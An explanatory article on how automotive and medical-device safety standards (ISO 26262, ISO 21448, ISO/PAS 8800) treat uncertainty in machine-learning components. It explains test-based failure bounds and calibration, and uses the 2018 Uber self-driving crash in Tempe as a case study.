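# How safety standards for machine learning in vehicles and medical devices treat model uncertainty

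## What safety standards assume, and what is uncertain about a learned model

Safety standards are published rules for designing, testing and documenting products that can hurt people. Makers of cars and medical devices have used them for decades. Most of the rules come from a way of engineering in which people first write down what a product must do and then check that it does. Machine learning partly reverses this order. Developers collect examples, an algorithm fits a model to them, and testing afterwards shows how often the model is right. The model will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can list in advance the inputs on which it will fail.

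An ML component is a part of a product whose behaviour is learned from data. For example, a pedestrian detector marks the people in images from a car's forward camera so that the car can brake. A retinal classifier takes a photograph of the back of a diabetic patient's eye and reports whether the patient should see a specialist. Model uncertainty is what is unknown about whether the component's output is correct, for one image or across its whole use.

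### Hazards, risk and what is left over

*Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, defines common vocabulary for people who draft standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Harm is injury or damage to people, property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. For the pedestrian detector, that means how often someone steps in front of the car, how often the detector misses them, and whether the driver brakes anyway. The risk from a given miss rate therefore depends on whether the car has an attentive driver.

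The procedure is a loop. A manufacturer identifies the users, the intended use and the misuse it can reasonably foresee, lists the hazards, and estimates the risk from each. If a risk is not tolerable, the manufacturer reduces it and goes round again. Guide 51 fixes the order of the remedies: first a design that removes or shrinks the hazard, then guards and protective devices, and information for users last, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. A line in the manual telling clinic staff to discard blurred eye photographs would be the weakest of these measures. Software that rejects the blurred photograph by itself would be stronger. The manufacturer must also validate the result, which in safety engineering means producing objective evidence that the product meets the needs of its intended use. (Machine-learning researchers use the same word for tuning a model.)

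The risk that remains after all this is the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether it is tolerable. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", and they warn that the public tends to understand "safe" as "protected from all hazards", which no product is. A known error rate therefore doesn't rule out a component in principle. The difficulty comes earlier, when the manufacturer has to estimate a probability.

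### Standards, specifications, guidance and law

A standard does not bind a manufacturer by itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification from a recognised standards body "with which compliance is not compulsory". A harmonised standard is one that a European body adopts at the European Commission's request to help apply a particular EU law. The Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal once the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover.

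ISO publishes several kinds of document that rank below a full International Standard. A Technical Specification covers work that is still developing, or on which agreement on a standard is not yet possible. A Publicly Available Specification, or PAS, meets an urgent market need and lasts at most six years, after which ISO turns it into a standard or withdraws it. A Technical Report contains only information. EU law uses "technical specification" more broadly, for any document that prescribes technical requirements, including a full standard.

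The grade matters because many of the documents on machine learning are in the less binding grades. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered TR 5469, is a Technical Report on AI and functional safety, which concerns whether protective electronics and software work correctly. It describes risk factors and methods but sets no requirements. A Technical Specification on the same subject, TS 22440, is to set them, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body. The catalogue entry for the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, lists a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

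Regulators also publish guidance, which explains how they read the law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, says in *Guidances* that its guidance documents describe its current thinking and should be read as recommendations, except where they cite a specific legal requirement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), guidance documents "do not legally bind the public or FDA", and a company may choose another approach, but it must follow laws and regulations.

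### Why a trained model fits badly

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, whereas in machine learning the rules come from the training data. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021), a review of 217 papers, concludes that a specification must now cover the data and the learning process as well as the code, and that most earlier standards do not fit. The free preview of ISO/IEC TR 5469 states that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it.

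The most basic problem is the missing specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, studied the main functional-safety standard for cars and found that it assumes fully specified behaviour, so that engineers can check each stage of the design against the one before. They give recognising a pedestrian as an example of a task that is hard to specify this way. A developer could filter out some false detections with a partial rule, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, but people learn categories like "pedestrian" partly from examples, and rules capture them only in part. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, shows that an instruction such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" does not specify which characteristics make someone a pedestrian, how distant or hidden a pedestrian the detector must be able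 to find, or how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something dangerous.

A training set does not replace the missing specification, because it contains only some of the inputs the component will meet and these may not represent the rest. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the set may omit them. Better engineering would not supply the specification either, since developers use machine learning for perception in large part because they lack one.

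Salay and colleagues advise designers to assume that an ML component will fail periodically. Testing can estimate the error rate, but with only a statistical guarantee. Even if the long-run rate were known exactly, one car's error rate over a finite period of driving may differ from it. Training twice on the same data may also produce two different models, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

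Salay and colleagues point out that most ordinary software, like a learned model, fails by giving a wrong output for some input, and that existing methods of failure analysis still apply to such failures. Failures without a fault in the usual sense are harder to deal with. For example, a detector that misses a man in a dark coat may be running exactly as its developers built it. Safety engineers call this kind of limitation a functional insufficiency, to distinguish it from a fault such as a broken wire or a programming mistake.

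### Two questions about error

A model's uncertainty can mean how often it errs across its use or how likely a particular output is to be wrong. A manufacturer needs the overall error rate to decide whether to release a product. Braking software acting on one image, or a nurse reading one patient's result, needs the probability of error for that output.

Burton puts the first question as a condition on a probability:

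P(the output meets its guarantee, given that the input meets the assumptions) ≥ acceptance criterion

The guarantee might be that the detector marks every pedestrian within a stated distance. The assumptions describe the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as road type and weather, that the driving system is designed for. Each input counts towards the failure rate in proportion to how often it occurs in that domain, so a very rare scene hardly affects the rate even if the detector fails on it every time. Burton adds that nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs for something as complex as road traffic, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

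The two answers can be far apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose 90% of a clinic's eye photographs are sharp and the classifier gets 2% of those wrong, while 10% are blurred and it gets 32% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. That figure is correct for the clinic as a whole, but it greatly understates the 32% chance of error for a patient whose photograph is blurred.

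Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each output. The score can be trusted only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the outputs are correct. In Burton's example, about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. The softmax value, the usual score from a neural network, may not be calibrated. One reason, according to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), is that learning theory's guarantees depend on conditions that often fail in practice, such as training data and real inputs following the same distribution.

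Good calibration also does not ensure that a model identifies its doubtful outputs. If the retinal classifier were right about 95% of the clinic's photographs and reported 95% confidence for every one, it would be perfectly calibrated across the clinic, but the nurse could not tell from its confidence that the blurred photograph was less reliable. A useful estimate must also be lower for doubtful cases than for easy ones. The component can then abstain, which means withholding an output when the estimate shows it is unreliable and leaving the photograph to a human reader. Engineers have methods for making these estimates while the product runs. Even with good estimates for single outputs, a detector can make too many errors to control the brakes on its own, for example if it reports 60% confidence in half of its outputs and is right about 60% of those.

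### Where the doubt comes from

Researchers commonly sort model uncertainty by whether more data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input itself. A distant person at night may cover only a few dark pixels, and a cataract may blur a photograph of the retina. More training images would not restore the lost detail. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A pedestrian detector's training data may not include anyone pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags, and a retinal classifier's may not include pictures from a newer make of camera.

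The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the kind of model chosen. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains that a richer model can sometimes capture structure in what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise. For example, a smudge in a single video frame may be recognizable as a walking person once the detector compares several frames. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues for dropping both terms because researchers have given them too many meanings. It proposes starting instead from the decision to be made and the consequences of getting it wrong.

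Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a counterexample to show that more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Suppose every training example comes from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, every label equals the same hidden bit, which was also set by a fair coin flip and about which the region 0 data contain no information. A model predicting a label in region 1 is then completely uncertain, and a million more examples from region 0 would not change that. One example from region 1 would remove all the uncertainty. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data reduces and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce.

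The construction is extreme, since a model trained on photographs from one camera does learn something about photographs from another. But Young also proves a version in which a small share of the data comes from region 1, and the model learns next to nothing about that region until the number of examples approaches one divided by the share. If a type of road scene makes up one image in 100,000 and resembles nothing else in the data, a developer needs roughly 100,000 images before the detector begins to learn it, whereas seeking out the scene deliberately takes much less effort.

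Distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use, can change the error rate even when the model stays the same. If a second clinic uses the retinal classifier with an older camera that blurs 40% of the photographs, the model still gets 2% of sharp images and 32% of blurred ones wrong. But its overall error rate is now 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 32% = 14%, almost three times the rate at the first clinic. This is the mild form of shift, in which only the mix of familiar cases changes. If the camera produced images unlike any in the training set, the 2% and 32% rates would also be uncertain.

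### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers run a component n times and it never fails. They cannot conclude that its failure rate is zero, but they can put a limit on it. If each test fails with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of passing one test is 1 − p and the chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the point at which a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, and by convention they set that at one chance in twenty:

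(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or equivalently n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Suppose a component passes n independent tests without a failure, where n is large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05. A component with a failure rate of p or higher would do this at most 5% of the time, so p is a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. For p = 5%, this takes 59 tests, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
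|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

For small p the 95% column is close to 3/p. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. If n patients have been observed without a given side effect, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* pairs the rule with the question of how thoroughly anyone looked for the effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If the retinal classifier grades 2,995 photographs without an error and only 59 of them come from one type of camera, the testers can exclude an overall error rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, but for that camera they can exclude only an error rate of 5%.

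The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, not the probability that this component's true failure rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate, made before testing, of how reliable the component was likely to be. The bound also assumes that no failures occur during testing. A single failure raises the required number of tests from 59 to 93 for a limit of 5%, and from three million to about 4.7 million for a limit of one in a million.

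The amount of further testing needed after a failure can also depend on what the log records about it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analyse a monitor that allows or overrides a self-driving car's next manoeuvre and can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a real danger. Their method combines earlier evidence with the test record and always takes the most pessimistic reading. In one scenario, the monitor fails once after some 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who takes account of the type of failure needs about ten trillion further clean decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one whose log records only that a failure occurred would require roughly a thousandth of that. These targets are illustrative, but it is worrying that the less detailed record supports the more optimistic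 conclusion.

Everything in the table depends on the tests being independent and on testers drawing them from the conditions of use. Driving data fit the first assumption poorly because successive images show the same street, the same light and often the same pedestrian, so a detector that handles one image will probably handle the next. A camera that takes 30 images a second records three million in about 28 hours, but no one would accept 28 hours of driving as proof of a one-in-a-million failure rate. Two photographs of one patient's eyes are not independent either.

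Salako and Muhammad call independence between their monitor's outcomes "only approximate, at best", so they model the outcomes as a chain in which each can depend on the one before, and let the assessor doubt that independence holds. The greater the doubt, the less confidence the same error-free record supports. With any such doubt, worst-case confidence at first grows with the number of error-free decisions and later declines towards zero. A poor monitor could also produce a very long error-free run if easy conditions tended to persist, and past some length this explanation becomes increasingly plausible relative to the explanation that the monitor is good.

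Distribution shift undermines the requirement about conditions of use, so a bound established for the classifier at the first clinic does not hold at the second. Burton asks for test inputs that both represent the conditions of use and can expose failures, and these aims conflict. A test set full of night scenes and half-hidden children will reveal more of the detector's weaknesses, but the detector's failure rate on that set will no longer match its failure rate on the road unless the testers weight each kind of scene by how often it occurs.

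Testers also need the model to stay the same throughout the test. If it is retrained, they have to start counting again unless they can argue that the earlier evidence still applies. They must know the right answer for every test, which is difficult when the car acts on its own output. If it brakes and nobody is hurt, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether braking was necessary. Even a sound bound on the component's failures does not establish a bound on harm, because a missed pedestrian and a needless stop differ in severity, and failed classifications do not translate directly into injuries per mile.

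The 95% figure does not cover any of these doubts. They belong to assurance uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the argument and evidence for a product's safety are complete and valid. Manufacturers often set these out in an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* counts the unknown gap between the failure rate that developers estimate and the rate that occurs in operation as part of this uncertainty, and says that closing the gap typically takes reasoned argument about the assumptions as well as statistics. Another three million images from the same dry, sunlit roads would halve the calculated bound but provide no evidence about how the model performs in rain.

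## ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the 2018 Tempe crash

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover much of the safety of a car's electronics. ISO 26262 deals with parts that break or contain a mistake, while ISO 21448 deals with parts that work as designed but still do something dangerous, such as a detector that misses a man in a dark coat. Investigators found nothing broken in the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

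### How ISO 26262 deals with faults

ISO published ISO 26262 in 2011 and revised it in 2018. The standard defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Engineers first list the ways a function could fail. They rate each resulting hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and whether the driver could prevent that harm. They then write a safety goal for each hazard, for example that the car must not brake hard without cause.

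The ratings determine each goal's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Hazards below level A need only ordinary quality management. Every requirement derived from a goal inherits its level, and higher levels require stricter work.

ISO 26262 limits the rate of random hardware failures to 100 FIT for ASIL B and C and 10 FIT for ASIL D (Texas Instruments, 2020). One FIT is one failure per billion hours (In Compliance Magazine), so a function at ASIL D may fail dangerously about once in 100 million hours. Nobody could test for that directly, since by the rule of three it would take some 300 million hours without a failure. Engineers instead combine historical failure rates for resistors, capacitors and lamps.

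These limits leave out systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design and affect every copy of the product. Software failures are systematic, and ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for them. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, write that the standard instead follows the principle that if a team develops software with enough rigour, the residual risk from software failure will be acceptable. They count 83 methods in the part on software, including coding rules, design reviews and tests. The ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each one. For example, at levels A and B the standard makes no recommendation about running independent copies of a function in parallel, but it recommends this at C and highly recommends it at D.

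A pedestrian detector fits this scheme poorly. The scheme sets a numerical limit on dangerous failures of the chip but not of the network running on it, although the network's error rate is the one developers can measure. ISO (2011) also excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, even where separate performance standards exist, so it does not cover how well the detector finds pedestrians when nothing is broken.

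### Which requirements fail for machine learning

Salay and colleagues found five areas in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 where ML components need different treatment. Besides the missing specification, their most concrete result is that about 40% of the 34 methods for individual software units do not apply to a trained model. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes makes code easier to read, but a neural network has no variable names. Methods that use only inputs and outputs, such as testing at boundary values, still apply unchanged. Salay and colleagues propose that the standard state the purpose of each method, such as making the implementation clearer, so that developers of ML components can achieve that purpose in another way.

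They also advise against end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. A complex system is normally assessed one component at a time, but an end-to-end network has no stable components because retraining can rearrange its internal structure. They doubt that better training data alone can make the error rate low enough for high-risk functions. They suggest running side by side pedestrian recognisers that use different models and training sets, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of a possible failure.

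Salay and colleagues are also concerned about the driver. Someone who believes the automation is more capable than it is may stop watching the road, which can lead to harm without any malfunction. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as the result of malfunctioning behaviour, so they ask for a broader definition.

A year later Salay and Czarnecki measured how much of the standard's checking survives. For each ASIL, a, they calculated a score:

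S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over all the methods m of one type. R is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that level and 1 if it recommends it. C is 1 if developers can still use the method and 0 if they cannot. Averaged over the four levels, the scores were:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
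| Specification exists, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Verification here means checking each design stage against the one before it. A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems, so it should do worse than either row shows. The scores weight methods by how strongly the standard recommends them, not by how many dangerous errors they catch.

To fill the gaps, Salay and Czarnecki propose new requirements, including a decision gate before a team commits to machine learning, partial specifications of behaviour, requirements for data sets, and architectures that tolerate a component's errors. They treat uncertainty in the data set as part of collecting and verifying the data, because an incomplete training set leaves doubt about how the component will behave. Assessing the data addresses that doubt during development. In Tempe the software also had to handle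 uncertainty about one object in the last few seconds before the collision.

### The crash, second by second

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records and published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had added an experimental driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself at about 45 mph on a dry, street-lit road, with one employee behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

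The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted where the object would go. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the prediction used a goal typical of the class, such as following the lane for a vehicle, and the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already located it.

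The software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it predicted that they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from such a person's measured speed that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did in Tempe.

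| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
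| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds |

The car slowed slightly from 1.5 seconds before impact because it was approaching a planned right turn, not because of the woman. At that point the software planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The woman died at the scene.

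### Where the uncertainty was lost

For 4.4 seconds the system tracked a pedestrian moving from left to right towards the car's lane, but it did not predict that she would cross the road. When its classification of her stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the road, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. When the classification changed, it predicted that she would stand still.

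The classifier switched between vehicle, bicycle and other within a few seconds, which showed that its classifications were uncertain, but the planning software didn't use that information. At each moment it treated the current class as correct, and each change of class also removed the evidence of the pedestrian's movement. The software generated several possible trajectories for an object, which allowed for some doubt about where a bicycle might go, but the NTSB's description includes no allowance for doubt about whether the object was a bicycle. The planner didn't need to resolve that question, because the recorded positions showed something moving towards the car's lane, whatever its class.

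ATG later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. When ATG ran the crash data through a version from September 2018, the software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This was the company's own simulation of a crash it had already studied, and that version included other changes, so the result does not show how much keeping the positions would have helped by itself.

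### One second without braking

ATG had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. ATG told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

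If the danger remained after one second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard to make an impact less severe.

Removing the delay alone would have changed little, because most of the chance to avoid the crash had already gone while the software was predicting the wrong paths. Only 1.2 seconds remained, and with deceleration limited to increasing at 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach the limit of 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph.

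The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever ATG's system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

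### The operator and the company

ATG relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, which was enough to prevent the crash.

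The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed ATG's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they get worse at it as the automation improves. ATG nevertheless went from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The company had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing the risk of testing on public roads. It accepted a large residual risk by relying on one person's attention, and no one was clearly responsible for judging whether that was reasonable.

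Neither the sensors nor the driving system reported a failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect. The system dropped the tracking history, ignored "other" objects, waited a second and did not brake hard because it was designed that way. ISO 26262 addresses deviations from the intended function, and the car did not deviate from it. Even a hardware failure rate well below the limit of 10 FIT would not have changed the outcome.

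### What ISO 21448 adds

ISO (2019) first issued ISO 21448 as a Publicly Available Specification. The full standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), replaced it and has been due for revision since October 2025. ISO sells the text, but a free preview contains the introduction, the definitions and the list of clauses. In the preview, ISO identifies a gap in ISO 26262, which "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". ISO concedes that a gap in the design could be called a systematic fault, but says such gaps need their own measures.

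A functional insufficiency, in these definitions, is a specification or a technical limitation that leads to dangerous behaviour. It causes harm only when a triggering condition activates it. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the poor recognition, and the triggering condition is the set of circumstances that make the system misread the sign. In Tempe, a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night activated at least two insufficiencies. The classifier could not classify the person consistently, and the specification for path prediction did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

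The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios, then change the design or restrict its use until the known hazardous scenarios carry an acceptable risk. An acceptance criterion sets the acceptable risk, for instance one accident per X kilometres, with X taken from traffic statistics. A validation target is a result that would show the criterion is met, such as Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour.

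The introduction to ISO 21448 assigns the insufficiencies of AI algorithms to that standard, but the standard contains little material specific to machine learning. The 2019 version had a two-page annex on "off-line training", meaning training completed before the product goes into use. The draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), had about six pages on "implications for machine learning". Both annexes are informative, so they offer guidance but set no requirements.

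ISO 21448:2022 defines 34 terms, but uncertainty and confidence are not among them. A note does describe the scene a vehicle perceives as "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous", and the bibliography includes two papers on estimating uncertainty with Bayesian methods. While the first version was in preparation, Salay and Czarnecki observed that it handled performance limits through hazard analysis and vehicle testing and had no requirements for developing the software itself. ISO/PAS 8800 now extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI.

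### Would ISO 21448 have exposed the problem?

ISO 21448 did not exist at the time of the March 2018 crash, and it covers vehicles in series production, which excludes the experimental car involved. Its activities can still be applied to the crash.

The most promising activity in ISO 21448 is the search for triggering conditions in Clause 7, which includes those that affect planning algorithms. ATG's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and ATG trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies. The staff therefore knew that people crossing away from crosswalks were a hazardous scenario, but the path-prediction software assigned them no goal. Comparing the software with what the staff knew would have revealed this gap before the car went out.

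Clause 10 then calls for tests of known scenarios, covering sensing, planning and the whole vehicle. A dummy pushing a bicycle across a test track at night would probably have revealed the changing classes and the lost history, but a tester might not have thought to include the bicycle. With a dummy alone, the classifier might have settled on "pedestrian", and the software might then have predicted the crossing correctly from the dummy's speed.

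The standard also classes a driver's failure to keep monitoring as indirect misuse, which developers must consider if they can reasonably foresee it. One of its examples combines a perception error with a distracted driver and a monitoring camera that fails to detect the distraction. ATG's cameras recorded the operator but did not warn her. After the crash, the company installed a system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds, and put a second person back in the car.

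ISO 21448 would have given ATG a better way to decide how to handle false alarms, but it would not have made the decision for the company. Both the 2019 version and the 2021 draft contain a worked example on setting an acceptable rate of false activations for emergency braking. A company that uses it has to state how many needless stops it will tolerate. ATG's one-second delay reduced needless braking but slowed responses to real dangers, and setting a criterion for each kind of error would have made that tradeoff explicit.

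### Measuring the unknown

Under Clause 11 of ISO 21448, developers evaluate the risk from hazardous scenarios they have not discovered. *Driving safety forward*, from the British standards body BSI, gives "appropriate coverage of the intended operating environment to discover unknown triggering conditions" as an example of a requirement, but the hard part is deciding what coverage is appropriate.

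ATG's record shows how little a large number of trips can prove. The route was 11.2 miles long, so 50,000 trips come to about 560,000 miles. In the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that ATG recorded in autonomous mode across its fleet, no test car had hit a pedestrian. Even if the system had driven all 560,000 miles itself, the rule of three would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one pedestrian struck per 187,000 miles. That calculation also assumes independent trips and unchanged software.

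Total mileage is a poor measure of how much evidence ATG's driving record provides about people crossing in front of its cars, because it doesn't show how often that happened. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours on the stretch of road where the crash happened, and a nearby concert had probably raised the numbers that day. About 16,800 vehicles a day drove north on the same road. Few of ATG's trips can have included a person crossing directly in front of the car, and fewer still a person with a bicycle at night.

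Finding a new hazardous scenario moves it into the known area but doesn't show how many remain unknown. If testers stop finding new ones, there may be few left, or the tests may be missing the places and conditions where they occur. ISO's definition of validation requires "a sufficient level of confidence" that the acceptance criteria will be met, but it gives no figure for that confidence, and its examples use the placeholders X and Y instead of numbers.

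## ISO/PAS 8800 applied to a stop-sign detector

Under ISO 21448, developers look for the conditions in which a car's perception fails, but the standard contains little on how a learned model comes to fail in them. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to parts of a car that use AI. According to ISO's summary, it applies to series-production vehicles and deals mainly with machine learning, but does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. It also covers AI outside perception, such as an engine controller that uses AI to tune its performance. Such a controller does not rely on sensing the road, so it falls outside ISO 21448.

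ISO sells the 172-page text. A free preview contains the introduction and the contents pages, and a worked example from BSI summarises many of the requirements.

### Causes, life cycle and argument

The introduction to PAS 8800 proposes a causal model of how functional insufficiencies arise in an AI system. Developers use this model to derive safety requirements and choose measures that reduce risk. For a stop-sign detector, the chain of causes might start with a training set that contains few pictures taken in heavy rain. The trained model then recognises signs poorly in rain, so the detector misses a stop sign in a downpour and the car drives on. Developers could use a different remedy for each link, such as collecting rainy pictures, testing separately in rain, or having the car slow down when its wipers run at full speed.

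PAS 8800 organizes this work as a life cycle, from requirements through design, data and testing to use on the road, with results at each stage feeding back into earlier ones. The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle set the AI system's safety requirements. If the system fails to meet a requirement for some or all inputs, its developers must tell those engineers, who can then change other parts of the vehicle to compensate. The life cycle therefore allows for a component that never fully meets its requirements.

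ISO concedes in the introduction to PAS 8800 that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because the uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes fast. It instead gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. This is a large change from ISO 26262, which has graded lists of methods and limits on hardware failures. Under PAS 8800, developers must argue that their chosen technology can meet the requirements and that their combination of measures is effective. They must also set their own pass mark for every test.

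That approach reflects the state of knowledge, but it puts a heavy burden on whoever assesses the argument. Two companies could follow PAS 8800 and accept very different error rates. PAS 8800 also doesn't cover hazard and risk analysis, so the number of stop signs a car may miss has to come from work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific standard.

### Where uncertainty appears in the document

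Several headings on the contents pages concern model uncertainty or assurance uncertainty:

| Clause | Heading | Question for a stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | The role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments | How much of the safety argument can rest on a measured miss rate? |
| 9.5.2 | Derivation of refined AI safety requirements to manage uncertainty | Which requirements follow from what the developers do not know about the model? |
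| 9.5.5 | Metrics, measurements and threshold design | What should they measure, and what is the pass mark? |
| 12.5.6 | Evaluation of the safety-related performance of the AI system | Do the test results support the claim? |
| 14 | Measures during operation | How will the company notice new kinds of error after sale? |

Clause 9.5.2 takes up about three pages. Clause 14 is longer and includes periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, collecting data from cars in use, and renewing approval after retraining. Under Clause 14, the argument made before sale is provisional, which suits a component whose inputs may change.

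Uncertainty about individual outputs plays a smaller role. ISO's August 2024 draft lists "Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification of AI models" as section G.4.4, which takes up about a page in an annex on design and development measures. The annex is informative, so it doesn't require developers to calibrate confidence scores, although the normative clauses could still lead them to do so. Another annex describes assurance claim points, which are places in an argument where the developer adds reasons for trusting an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence.

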